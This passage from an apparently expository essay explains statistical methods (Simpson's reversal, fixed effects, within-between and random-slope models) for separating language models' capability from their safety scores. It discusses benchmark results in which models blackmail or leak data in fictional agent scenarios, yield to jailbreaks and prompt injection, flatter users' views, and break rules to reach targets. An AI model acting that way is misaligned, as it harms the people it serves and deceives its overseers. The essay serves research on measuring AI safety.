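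We can still test whether the six developers' correlations, taken together, differ from zero by more than chance would explain. For a rank correlation among *n* unrelated models, the expected square is 1/(*n* − 1). If we square each developer's correlation, multiply by *n* − 1 and add up the six results, chance alone gives 6 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.5. The total is 12.3 for the misalignment column and 8.7 for the jailbreak column. So at least some of the misalignment correlations probably reflect real trends, while the jailbreak ones could easily be noise. This is only a rough check, because it treats every order of a developer's models as equally likely, and models from one company often descend from one another.

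### A third safety measure with the same pattern

The audit also contains results for AgentHarm, a benchmark that measures how much of a harmful task a model completes when it has tools. *Safety, or Just Capability?* doesn't report correlations by developer for this test, but it lists every model's score, so they are easy to calculate. These are the figures for the three developers with at least three models in the list, alongside GPQA results from the companies.

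| Developer | Model | GPQA | AgentHarm safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 0.31 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1-nano | 50.3% | 0.42 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 53.6% | 0.47 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1-mini | 65.0% | 0.51 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 66.3% | 0.60 |
| OpenAI | o3-mini | 77.2% | 0.77 |
| Meta | Llama-3.1-8B | 30.4% | 0.89 |
| Meta | Llama-3.1-70B | 46.7% | 0.78 |
| Meta | Llama-3.3-70B | 50.0% | 0.39 |
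| Mistral | Mistral-Nemo | 28.0% | 0.35 |
| Mistral | Mixtral-8x22B | 33.2% | 0.24 |
| Mistral | Mistral-Large | 44.0% | 0.24 |

OpenAI's six models rank in the same order on capability and safety. If the two measures were unrelated, a perfect rank correlation, positive or negative, would occur only 2 times in 720. At Meta, safety falls steadily as capability rises, and at Mistral it falls and then levels off. The rank correlation across all 18 models in the list is +0.12, which on its own would wrongly suggest that capability has little to do with safety among OpenAI's models on this test.

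AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Meta's smallest model may score 0.89 partly because it is too weak to finish the tasks. If so, some of the decline in Meta's scores comes from growing competence rather than growing willingness to do harm. This can't explain OpenAI's trend, because its stronger models completed less of the harmful work even though they were presumably more capable of it.

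Release date can't explain all of OpenAI's trend. The company released the three GPT-4.1 models together, and their scores rise from 0.42 to 0.60 with capability, though the models may have had different amounts of safety training. Wang and colleagues also point out that an OpenAI model graded AgentHarm. They had a Gemini model grade the same responses for refusals, and its results correlated at 0.69 with the AgentHarm scores, which is fairly strong but leaves room for some bias.

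The contrast between companies may arise because OpenAI gives its more capable models more safety training, while Meta and Mistral give all of theirs similar amounts. By the omitted-variable formula, this difference could produce opposite slopes even if capability had the same direct effect at every company. But Google is also a rich company with a large safety team, and both its correlations in the earlier table are negative. Four Google models are too few to determine whether Google is a real exception.

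### Safety differences at the same capability

Wang and colleagues also asked whether developers differ in safety after accounting for capability. They ranked the models by safety, removed the part of each rank that capability predicts, and compared what was left across the seven organisations that had at least three models. Differences between organisations accounted for 51% of the remaining variation in misalignment safety and 67% in jailbreak safety.

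With seven groups and 33 models, differences between groups would account for a fair share of the variation even by chance. Wang and colleagues therefore report a corrected effect size, where 0 is the value expected by chance and 1 means that the developer accounts for all the variation. It is 0.34 for misalignment and 0.57 for jailbreaks. Leaving out one organisation at a time gives a range of 0.27 to 0.39 for misalignment and 0.41 to 0.69 for jailbreaks.

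OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 have about the same capability score, but o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of decisions, Grok-4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%.

Developers therefore differ in average safety, which is another condition for a reversal. But these effect sizes don't show that a company's methods caused the differences. The capability score covers knowledge and reasoning but not skill as an agent, where Epoch AI found Claude models to be distinctive. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and give no *p*-value because models aren't interchangeable between companies. They add that they ran each model only once on each test, and that the fictional scenarios can't be used to estimate harm in real use. The misalignment measure is also the less consistent of the two, since scores on its blackmail and leaking halves agree only moderately.

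A single distinctive company can account for most of an apparent developer effect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares the reasoning of 25 models in strategic games and finds that models from different providers are on average 1.33 times as far apart as models from the same provider. Without Anthropic, whose models closely resemble one another, the ratio drops to 1.0, so models from the same provider are no more alike than models from different providers. The safety differences that Wang and colleagues found depend less on Anthropic. When they left it out, the effect size fell from 0.34 to 0.27 for misalignment and from 0.57 to 0.54 for jailbreaks.

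Other studies find smaller differences between families of models. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports on 34 models under six conditions of use, such as answering without reference material. Model family accounted for 8% of the variation in high-risk errors and 17% in dangerous overconfidence, while the conditions accounted for 45% and 38%. Excluding the variation due to conditions, family accounts for about 15% of the remaining variation in high-risk errors and 27% in overconfidence. These shares are still well below the figures for jailbreaks, perhaps because company policy affects medical accuracy less than it affects whether models refuse forbidden requests.

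A model's size and release date can also matter more than its developer. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 270 harmful instructions to 72 models controlling a simulated hospital robot. They found that size and release date were the main determinants of safety among the open-weight models. The median open-weight model violated medical ethics in response to 72.8% of the instructions, compared with 23.7% for the median closed model. The closed models all came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so this is partly a comparison between companies. Google has models in both groups, which makes it a little easier to separate the effect of developer from that of release type.

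### Trends that change with the test

Across 13 models in the 2026 prompt-injection competition, GPQA scores and attack success had a correlation of −0.31 (*p* = 0.3). Within the Claude family, however, attacks succeeded less often as capability rose, with success rates of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. The three Claude models were not tested under the same conditions, because Dziemian and colleagues left step-by-step reasoning on for Haiku and turned it off for the other two.

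A benchmark of personal advice has the opposite result for Claude. For *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 requests for help, each from a person whose circumstances rule out the obvious solution, such as a stateless person who can't safely go to the police. An AI judge scored 15 models' answers from 1 to 5 on several scales. The scale called "Capability" measured whether the person could actually follow the advice, rather than the model's general ability. Two others measured how physically and socially safe the advice was to follow.

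The correlation between feasibility and average safety across the 15 models, calculated from their published scores, is 0.92. The four OpenAI models rank in the same order on both measures, as do the four Google models. Anthropic has only two models in the set. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on feasibility but 0.09 points lower on average safety.

A fall of 0.09 on a five-point scale between two models is too small to mean much. The 0.92 also needs caution, because the same judge gave both scores to the same answers, and advice that a person can't follow is often dangerous to attempt. Still, Google's models get safer as they improve on this test, while in Wang and colleagues' panel the correlation at Google was negative for both kinds of safety. The sign of a developer's trend can evidently differ from one study to another.

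The trend at Google also changed between generations. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compares the sycophancy of Google's larger Pro models with that of its smaller Flash models, on a scale where higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| Gemini generation | Pro | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.94 | 1.71 |
| 3.0 | 1.46 | 1.53 |

In generation 2.5 the larger Gemini model was clearly more sycophantic than the smaller one, and in generation 3.0 it was slightly less so. Both differences are statistically significant, but the test uses thousands of answers from only a few models. It shows that these particular models differ, but is only weak evidence about whether larger Gemini models in general are more or less sycophantic. Both sizes became less sycophantic between generations, and the larger improved by more than twice as much. A correlation between size and sycophancy across all the Gemini models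 would mix the effect of size with that improvement.

Newer models don't consistently do better or worse than their predecessors across developers either. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests whether agents break rules to reach a target, and compares an older and a newer model from each of nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The newer model did better in five families and worse in four. Four of the nine changes were small enough to be sampling noise, including those for Claude Opus and both Qwen families. The paper gives most weight to two families that got worse, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's GPT.

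OpenAI's newer model therefore broke rules more often on this benchmark, while in Wang and colleagues' panel the company's more capable models were less likely to blackmail or leak and better at resisting jailbreaks. The two comparisons used different releases, and a newer model isn't necessarily more capable. But a researcher who had only one of these tests could conclude either that OpenAI's models become safer as they advance or that they become less safe, depending on the test, even when comparing only the company's own models.

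## Training experiments that hold the developer constant

Even a comparison within one company relies on models that the company chose to build and release. An experimenter can instead copy one model, train the copies differently and test them all. The copies share a developer, a release date and their original training data, so any difference between them comes from the added training or from chance. The experimenter also decides how much safety effort each copy gets, which removes the arrow from investment to safety effort in the causal diagram.

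Scale is harder to control because few researchers can afford to train a large model several times. In most studies of scale, researchers take a family of models that a company has already built in several sizes and train each model further.

### Sycophancy in Google's PaLM models

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, tested PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. They told each model what the user thought, then asked it questions with no correct answer about politics, philosophy and language research. They measured how often the model's answer matched the user's view, so a higher rate is less safe. The rate rose by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. Instruction training also raised the rate, by 26.0% in the smallest model.

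If these figures are percentage points, as seems likely, instruction tuning made the smallest model almost as sycophantic as an untuned PaLM 67 times its size. A reader who compared only those two models would see a gap of only about 4 points and might conclude that size hardly matters.

When Wei and colleagues removed the user's biography, the models no longer favoured the answers that would have matched the user's opinion, so they had been responding to that opinion. But larger models may just be better at working out which answer fits a given user, and this skill could explain some of the rise in matching answers with model size.

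Wei and colleagues wrote training examples in which a user agrees or disagrees with a claim at random, and the right answer depends only on whether the claim is true. They then trained four instruction-tuned models, two of them with 62 billion parameters, on these examples. Sycophancy fell in all four, by 4.7% to 10.0%.

The researchers also tested the models on 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before the new training, all but the smallest model rejected nearly all of these sums, but tended to accept them when the user, a mathematics professor, agreed with them. After the training, the larger models rejected the sums whatever the user thought, while the smallest began to accept all of them.

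The training data differed slightly between model sizes, because Wei and colleagues removed the claims each model got wrong when the prompt included no user opinion. They suspect the smallest model was mostly guessing, which would have made this filter useless. They also didn't test true sums, so a model that learned to disagree with everything would have got a perfect score.

Training on the safety data did not clearly reduce capability. Scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, changed by −1.6% to +0.6%. As a control, Wei and colleagues gave the models ordinary instruction training for the same number of steps, which changed the scores by −3.6% to +0.7%. Without this control, a reader might have attributed the 1.6% loss to the safety data.

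### Size and tuning in newer models

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) later reached a different conclusion about model size, at least for facts, in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested 56 open-weight models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. They chose questions that each model could answer, then pressed it towards a wrong answer, for instance by citing an expert. A "flip" means that the model abandoned the right answer.

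Whether a model flips depends on how strongly it favours the truth beforehand and how far the pressure moves it. De Marez and colleagues measure the first as a margin,

*S*₀ = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer)

and the model flips if the pressure lowers the margin by more than *S*₀. Suppose that a small model has a margin of 2 and the pressure takes away 3. It ends at −1 and flips. If a larger model has a margin of 5 and loses 4, it ends at +1 and keeps its answer, even though the pressure moved it further. Flip rates therefore partly measure how firmly a model knows its facts, which is closer to capability than to safety.

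Flip rates fell with size among the instruction-tuned models. They showed no clear trend among base models, because larger base models had bigger margins but were also slightly more sensitive to pressure. That greater sensitivity may explain part of the disagreement with the PaLM result, since sensitivity matters more on questions of opinion, which have no true answer. But it doesn't explain the disagreement for tuned models, because those in the newer families became less sensitive with size, while tuned PaLM models became more sycophantic.

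De Marez and colleagues also compared 23 base models with their tuned versions, using each model's flip rate under the pressure that affected it most. Tuning lowered the rate in 17 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. Among pairs below 7 billion parameters, the median decrease was 9 points and the median increase was 42. The smallest PaLM's failure on false sums thus has parallels in newer models. This evidence is weaker than an experiment would be, because these are companies' finished models and a company may tune its small models differently from its large ones.

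Studies that follow one model through its training stages can show at which stage a change occurs. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) follows three open models, SmolLM3, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. On a test where users push back against answers about mathematics and medicine, all three ended up more sycophantic than their base models. Preference training, which teaches a model to produce answers that people or other models rate highly, added little to this, lowering sycophancy in two of the models and raising it by 3.3 points in the third.

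That rise from base to finished model agrees with the PaLM study but conflicts with the 17 pairs in which tuning helped. The test format may matter, because De Marez and colleagues compared the probabilities of two fixed answers, while *Don't Blame The Preferences* used an AI judge to assess written responses. The wider literature is also inconsistent. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which scaling increased sycophancy and another, of 17 models, in which it strengthened resistance.

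### The safety tax

Other experiments keep a model's size fixed and change only its safety training. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that another group had made by training Alibaba's Qwen-32B-instruct on worked solutions. They trained one copy on DirectRefusal, a set of 1,000 harmful questions with brief fixed reasoning and a refusal, and another on 1,000 examples from SafeChain, which have long reasoning before the answer. They then measured each version's accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions it answered harmfully.

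| Model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Both datasets made the model safer and less accurate. DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model less accurate than it was before the reasoning training.

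Reasoning training raised accuracy by 22.6 points and harmful answers by 43.7, or 1.93 points of harm for each point of accuracy. DirectRefusal lowered accuracy by 30.9 points and harmful answers by 59.6, which is also a ratio of 1.93. The match is a coincidence, but it puts the first three models in the table almost perfectly on one line. Someone who had only the scores could not tell that the first step was capability training that reduced safety and the second was safety training that reduced capability.

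A negative slope within a developer may therefore arise because the developer gave some models more safety training, which reduced their capability, rather than because capability makes models less safe. In the omitted-variable formula, this is the case where effort falls as capability rises.

*SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a later paper on training reasoning models, defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance between the model before safety training and the model after it. This definition attributes the whole drop to safety training, but the PaLM control showed that ordinary further training can also lower scores by a few points. A fairer estimate would subtract the change in a copy trained for equally long on harmless material, but Huang and colleagues had no such copy. A control would matter little for the 31-point loss from DirectRefusal, but it could change how we interpret SafeChain's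 7-point loss. One of the three tests also has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes the three-test average by more than a point.

DirectRefusal's short, fixed reasoning might also have trained the model to reason less on every task. But *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which shorter reasoning gave a better balance of safety and accuracy, so short reasoning alone probably isn't the cause.

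The size of the tax depends heavily on the method. SafeChain's creators had reported that it improved reasoning on some tests, whereas Huang and colleagues found losses on all three of their tests. Other researchers have tried taking safety examples from an existing reasoning model, or freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that such methods reduce the tax but leave a slight loss in reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* aims to remove that loss with reinforcement learning on moderately difficult examples, using rewards that can be checked automatically.

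Companies' models may also lose less reasoning ability from safety training than these experiments suggest. Huang and colleagues trained on safety data alone, after reasoning training had finished. DeepSeek's report on its R1 model describes a final stage that trained for harmlessness and reasoning together.

### Several organisations, one base model

A developer can influence a model through the base model it builds or through what it does afterwards. Open base models help separate the two, because several organisations can train the same one. Huang and colleagues compared s1.1-32B with reasoning models from two other groups, and stated that all three began as Qwen-32B-instruct. The accuracy figures here are for GPQA only.

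| Model | GPQA | Harmful answers | Harmful answers after DirectRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 40.4% | 16.7% | – |
| LIMO32B | 49.5% | 29.5% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek32B | 55.6% | 50.7% | 6.3% |
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% | 60.4% | 0.8% |

The three groups' models differ by 31 points in harmful answers. All three groups used the same base model, so it can't explain this gap. The more accurate models gave more harmful answers, but three groups are too few to rule out chance. The groups also used different training data, so accuracy may not be the cause.

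DirectRefusal shrank the range from 31 points to 5.5. In this comparison, 1,000 safety examples mattered more than which group had done the reasoning training. SafeChain was less reliable. It lowered LIMO32B's GPQA score by 8 points and raised its rate of harmful answers from 29.5% to 30.5%. DeepSeek32B's score fell by only 1 point, or two questions, and its rate of harmful answers fell by 8.6 points. Huang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek32B lost so little because SafeChain's examples came from another DeepSeek model and therefore resembled what DeepSeek32B already wrote.

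Each group's model appears in three versions: as released, trained with DirectRefusal, and trained with SafeChain. GPQA and safety are negatively correlated across all nine versions, across the groups' averages, and within each group, so there is no Simpson's reversal.

The opposite design gives different base models the same training. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applies one method for reducing sycophancy to five models of 3 to 4 billion parameters: SmolLM3, Llama, Phi-3, Qwen3 and Gemma. Only the original weights and the numerical precision vary. If sycophancy falls in all five, the method is the likely cause. If it falls by different amounts, the base models probably respond differently to the same effort. In the omitted-variable formula, *g* would then vary between developers.

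### Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, both released in September, as the same model with different safeguards, so comparing them holds even the weights constant. Fable is open to the public, and its classifiers screen for risky requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. On most interfaces, an older Claude model answers flagged requests. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users.

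The safeguards seem to reduce measured capability. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. The gap is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real. Anthropic gives no separate cybersecurity scores for Fable, because the classifiers send nearly all such tasks to Claude Opus 4.8.

The card has less evidence on how Fable and Mythos compare in safety. Anthropic ran its main tests of harmful requests without the production safeguards, and without them the two are the same model. It did vary the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. These are the shares of responses to harmful requests that gave no harmful help, first with no system prompt and then with the one from Anthropic's consumer site.

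| Model | No system prompt | Consumer site |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |

Fable 5.1 is the least safe of the four models without a system prompt but almost ties for safest with one. The prompt improves its score by 4.9 points, about twice the gap between the best and worst models without a prompt. A study that tested one company's models through a consumer app and another's without a system prompt could easily mistake this effect for a difference between developers.

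Anthropic also compared Fable and Mythos with safeguards on, in about 720 simulated scenarios. Mythos was slightly more willing to help with forbidden cyberattacks, since it had no cyber classifiers in this test. But Fable, the more restricted release, did slightly worse on several other measures because the older models that took over from it were less well aligned.

For the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had tested Mythos and inferred that Fable's alignment would be similar because the underlying model was the same. This inference is reasonable for the weights alone, but the later results show that safeguards can change the behaviour of the whole system.

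### Where experiments and comparisons of released models disagree

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), by researchers at Huawei, compares 32 models and finds that the three safest, two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS series and one Qwen model, are all reasoning models. The researchers treat this as evidence that reasoning makes models safer. But in the experiments on Qwen-32B-instruct, reasoning training raised the rate of harmful answers from 16.7% to between 29.5% and 60.4%.

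Developer-level confounding could explain the conflict. OpenAI and Alibaba may have added safety training along with reasoning, while the three groups that retrained Qwen-32B-instruct may have trained mainly for reasoning. The Huawei researchers also report that post-training and distillation may systematically reduce safety, which fits this explanation. But as with the TruthfulQA results, findings from two different sets of models don't establish a Simpson's reversal.

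The PaLM results on sycophancy agree with the *Safetywashing* chat panel, where, on average, sycophancy also rose with capability within developers. The experiments make it more plausible that differences in safety training produced the opposite trends in the 2026 agent-safety audit, since 1,000 examples can change the rate of harmful answers by tens of points. The experiments don't show that the companies in the audit differed in this way.

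These results may not hold for today's leading models. The PaLM models are several years old, and the safety-tax experiments used 32-billion-parameter models, with no repeated training runs reported. The experiments also change only one thing at a time, whereas a company that builds a more capable model usually changes its safety training too. The extra safety training makes up for the loss in some cases but not others. DirectRefusal more than undid the harm from reasoning training, although it also removed all the gains in accuracy. The anti-sycophancy data lowered the largest PaLM's rate by less than 9 points, compared with a rise of almost 30 from the smallest PaLM to the largest.

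## Regression methods that separate developers from capability

Training experiments hold the developer constant, but few researchers can retrain the leading companies' models. Most have only the capability score, safety score and developer of each released model. To separate the developer's influence from capability, they must use regression, which fits an equation that predicts a model's safety score from its capability score and developer.

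The simplest version, pooled regression, leaves the names out:

safety = *a* + *b* × capability + residual

For the nine models, least squares gives safety = 40 + 4 × capability. The slope is +4 rather than −5 because the equation leaves out safety effort, as the omitted-variable formula showed.

### A separate intercept for each developer

Developer fixed effects replace the single constant *a* with one constant for each developer:

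safety = *a*(developer) + *b* × capability + residual

Fitting this equation gives the same slope as subtracting each developer's average from its models' scores and fitting one line to what remains. For the nine models, the within-developer totals are 6 and −30, so the slope is −30/6 = −5. The constants are 55 for A, 85 for B and 115 for C.

The difference between two developers' constants measures how much safer one is than the other at equal capability. By this measure, B is 30 points safer than A, although its average safety score is only 15 points higher. The gap in averages is smaller because B's models are 3 points more capable on average, which lowers their safety by 15 points.

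If a regression includes the developer but leaves out capability, its estimate of the developer's effect can also reflect differences in capability. *RefusalBench* (2026), which covers requests about biological research, estimates whether Anthropic's models refuse more often than other companies' models. The regression controls for each prompt's subfield and tier but not for each model's capability, so its estimate combines the effect of Anthropic's policies with any effect that capability has on refusals.

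Fixed effects, like any comparison within developers, can't correct for the extra care a company takes with its flagship model. They also discard a lot of information. A developer with a single model adds nothing to the estimate of the slope, because that model doesn't differ from the developer's average.

Fixed effects also cannot estimate the influence of anything that never varies within a developer, such as its home country. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The answers are stated opinions rather than safety traits, but the statistics are the same. After adjustment for price, release date and other variables, the odds given by Chinese developers' models were 1.25 times those given by American developers'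 models. Kauk could not have estimated that ratio with a fixed effect for every developer, since each developer belongs to only one region.

Errors in the capability score also shrink the slope more once the developers' averages are removed. Suppose each of the nine capability scores contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The errors add about 6 to the sum of squared distances within developers, doubling it and shrinking the slope from −5 to about −2.5. They add about 8 to the pooled total of 60, so the pooled slope falls only from 4 to about 3.5. A weak slope within developers may therefore be due only to benchmarks that are too coarse to separate one company's models.

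Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *XL-SafetyBench*, subtracted averages in the same way, but for models and languages instead of developers. They tested resistance to jailbreaks and awareness of local taboos in ten countries. Capability correlated at −0.47 with attack success rate and +0.84 with cultural sensitivity. Subtracting the averages for each model and language changed these correlations to −0.03 and +0.23.

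Almost all of the link between capability and jailbreak resistance in the data therefore came from differences between models or between languages. Safety training could explain those differences, but so could capability itself. Subtracting a model's average also removes its general level of capability, so a real correlation can vanish under fixed effects.

### Both slopes in one equation

The economist Yair Mundlak proposed a method in 1978 that keeps the comparison between groups instead of discarding it. Statisticians now call it the within-between model. It splits each capability score into the developer's average and the model's deviation from that average:

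safety = *a* + *b*(within) × deviation + *b*(between) × developer's average + residual

For the nine models, safety = 35 − 5 × deviation + 5 × average. For example, A's weakest model is 1 point below A's average of 2, so its safety is 35 + 5 + 10 = 50.

Researchers in many fields use the split. *Umm... With Transformers?* (2026) applies it to hesitation sounds in four Slavic parliaments, with each speaker as a group. The split separates whether fast talkers hesitate more than slow ones from whether a given speaker hesitates more when speeding up. A single coefficient for speech rate would mix the two.

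An equivalent version uses a model's capability itself together with its developer's average, which for the nine models gives

safety = 35 − 5 × capability + 10 × developer's average

The 10 is the difference between the two slopes. If it were zero, comparisons within and between developers would agree. In the example, the difference comes entirely from effort, which adds 30 points of safety for every 3 points of average capability. With real data, it could come from anything that distinguishes the developers, so the between slope of +5 describes how they differ but doesn't estimate the effect of capability.

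In ordinary linear regression, the within slope from Mundlak's method always equals the fixed-effects slope, but the two can differ in more complex equations. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compares how people and reasoning models spend effort on problems, and treats each problem as a group. Its main contrast between people and models is negative with both methods, but the size changes from −0.66 with fixed effects to −0.79 with Mundlak's method.

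Kauk split the AI models' reasoning setting in this way, treating each model as a group. Within a model, one step up in reasoning left the model's own estimate of the risk unchanged, with an odds ratio of 1.00. The ratio between models was 0.98. For the upper end of the range the models gave, both ratios were 1.03. For the lower end, the ratio was 0.96 within models and 0.88 between them. The two comparisons roughly agree here, so combining them would have lost little.

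### Why random intercepts mix the two slopes

Many researchers use random intercepts instead of fixed effects. The equation looks almost the same:

safety = *a* + *u*(developer) + *b* × capability + residual

Now *u* is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero, and the regression estimates the variance of that distribution instead of a separate constant for each developer. This requires *u* to be unrelated to capability. If *u* is unrelated, comparisons within and between developers estimate the same *b*, and using both gives a more precise estimate than using only one.

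Safety effort is part of *u*, however. If developers with more capable models also put in more effort, the between-developer comparison is biased, and a random-intercept regression averages it with the within-developer one. When every developer has *n* models, the estimate is

*b* = (*W* × within slope + *θB* × between slope) / (*W* + *θB*)

where *W* and *B* are the squared capability distances within and between developers (6 and 54 for the nine models), and

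*θ* = residual variance / (residual variance + *n* × developer variance)

The formula gives the pooled slope when *θ* = 1 and approaches the within slope as *θ* approaches zero. Values of *θ* between zero and one give a mixture of the two slopes.

| Developer variance ÷ residual variance | *θ* | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +4.00 |
| 1 | 0.250 | +1.92 |
| 2.67 | 0.111 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.032 | −2.75 |
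| 100 | 0.003 | −4.71 |

The within-developer slope is −5 and the between-developer slope is +5 in every row, but an analyst could report a positive, zero or negative effect depending on how noisy the safety scores are. More models per developer would bring the estimate closer to −5 by reducing *θ*.

The software also has to estimate the two variances, and it can get them badly wrong. If each developer's middle model scores 4 points lower on safety and the other two score 2 points higher, A's models score 52, 41 and 42. Maximum likelihood, a standard way of fitting such equations, then gives a slope of −4.3. If the changes are 6 and 3 points instead, A's models score 53, 39 and 43, and the slope jumps to +4.0. Neither set of changes affects the developers' averages or the slopes within developers, so fixed effects give −5 in both cases. The maximum likelihood slope turns positive because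 the developers' averages lie on a rising line, and with enough noise, the best fit is that capability raises safety and developers don't otherwise differ.

Adding each developer's average capability to the random-intercept equation solves the problem, because the average absorbs the part of *u* that rises with capability. The result is the within-between model again.

Kauk used random intercepts for developers and for models within developers, but didn't split price, the study's stand-in for capability, into differences within and between developers. A tenfold higher price was associated with 1.29 times the stated odds of catastrophe. This ratio doesn't show whether a developer's more expensive models give higher risk estimates than its cheaper ones, or whether models from more expensive developers give higher estimates in general.

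Choosing models carefully can prevent much of the mixing. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) studied school mathematics problems in 15 languages, rather than safety, in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*. Their regression has random intercepts for model families, which are close to what we have called lineages. It has one slope for size across all families and no term for a family's average size. However, they chose their models to form a grid of families and sizes. If every family covered the same sizes, the average size wouldn't differ between families, so *B* would be zero and the formula would give the within-family slope whatever the value of *θ*.

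A real grid has gaps, so some mixing remains. Random intercepts also don't explain why families differ. Enevoldsen and colleagues found that, among families with public training data, the gap between English and other languages ranged from 41.7 in OLMo 2 to −20.7 in Apertus, which did worse in English. They hesitate to attribute the variation to the share of English in the training data, because the families also differ in further training and release date.

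### When developers' slopes have different signs

All the equations so far give every developer the same slope, which is misleading when the slopes differ. In the mixed-signs case from the beginning, the slopes were −5, 0 and +5 at A, B and C. Fixed effects and the within-between model would both give a slope of zero, which is correct only for B. The correlations for misalignment safety in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, which ran from −1.00 at Mistral to +0.71 at Anthropic, suggest that real developers' slopes could also differ in sign.

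One remedy is to fit a separate slope for each developer, but a slope based on three or four models can be far off by chance. Random slopes are a compromise. Each developer's slope is the average slope *b* plus a random deviation *v*:

safety = *a* + *u*(developer) + (*b* + *v*(developer)) × deviation + *c* × developer's average + residual

The regression estimates how much slopes vary between developers, then pulls each developer's slope towards the average. The pull is stronger for developers with fewer models. Suppose true slopes have a standard deviation of 5 and safety scores contain noise with a standard deviation of 10. For a developer with three models spaced 1 point apart in capability, noise adds a variance of 100/2 = 50 to the estimated slope, while the variance of true slopes is 25. The developer's own slope gets a weight of 25/(25 + 50), or one third, and the average slope gets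 the rest. If the average were zero, C's slope of +5 would shrink to about +1.7.

*DEPART* (2026), a study of performance differences between languages, uses random effects because its 7 models, about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages form hundreds of pairs, and a free constant for each pair would mostly fit noise. The regression also gives each model its own random slope for the number of pieces the model splits a language's words into.

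Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, use random slopes for model families. Their benchmark tests factual knowledge in 91 languages, not safety. They model the log-odds of a correct answer, and part of their equation is

(*β*₁ + *b*(family)) × log(number of parameters)

so accuracy can rise with size at a different rate in each family. These are the slopes for questions whose answers don't depend on the region.

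| Family | Models | Slope on log size |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 2 | 0.079 |
| Aya Expanse | 2 | 0.284 |
| Qwen | 8 | 0.315 |
| Llama | 2 | 0.340 |
| Mistral | 2 | 0.415 |
| Gemma | 6 | 0.567 |

Gemma's slope is seven times Apertus's, so the average would describe both families poorly. All six slopes are positive, though, so the average would still give the right direction. A safety researcher could use the same equation with safety as the outcome and capability in place of size. It would be more useful there if the slopes differ in sign.

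Four of the six families have only two models, so each of their slopes is estimated from a single difference and pulled towards the average. Romanou and colleagues left out a seventh family, Tiny Aya, because all four of its models have 3.35 billion parameters, so a slope for size can't be estimated.

A regression with random slopes can still mix within-group and between-group comparisons. Romanou and colleagues include model size but not each family's average size, so their average slope could be too steep if families with larger models are also better for other reasons. Anyone using their equation to separate capability from safety effort would need to add the family averages.

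### When release date uses up all the variation

Developer constants don't remove the influence of release date, so an analyst may want to control for both developer and date, but this can leave no variation in capability to analyse. Suppose that developers A, B and C each release their weakest model in the first quarter of a year, the next in the second and the strongest in the third. Their capability scores then form a grid, with one score for each developer in each quarter.

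| Developer | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Average | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

To control for both developer and quarter, we subtract the developer's average and the quarter's average from each score and add back the overall average. For A's first model this gives 1 − 2 − 4 + 5 = 0, and the result is also zero for the other eight models. The slope is then zero divided by zero, so the regression can't estimate it.

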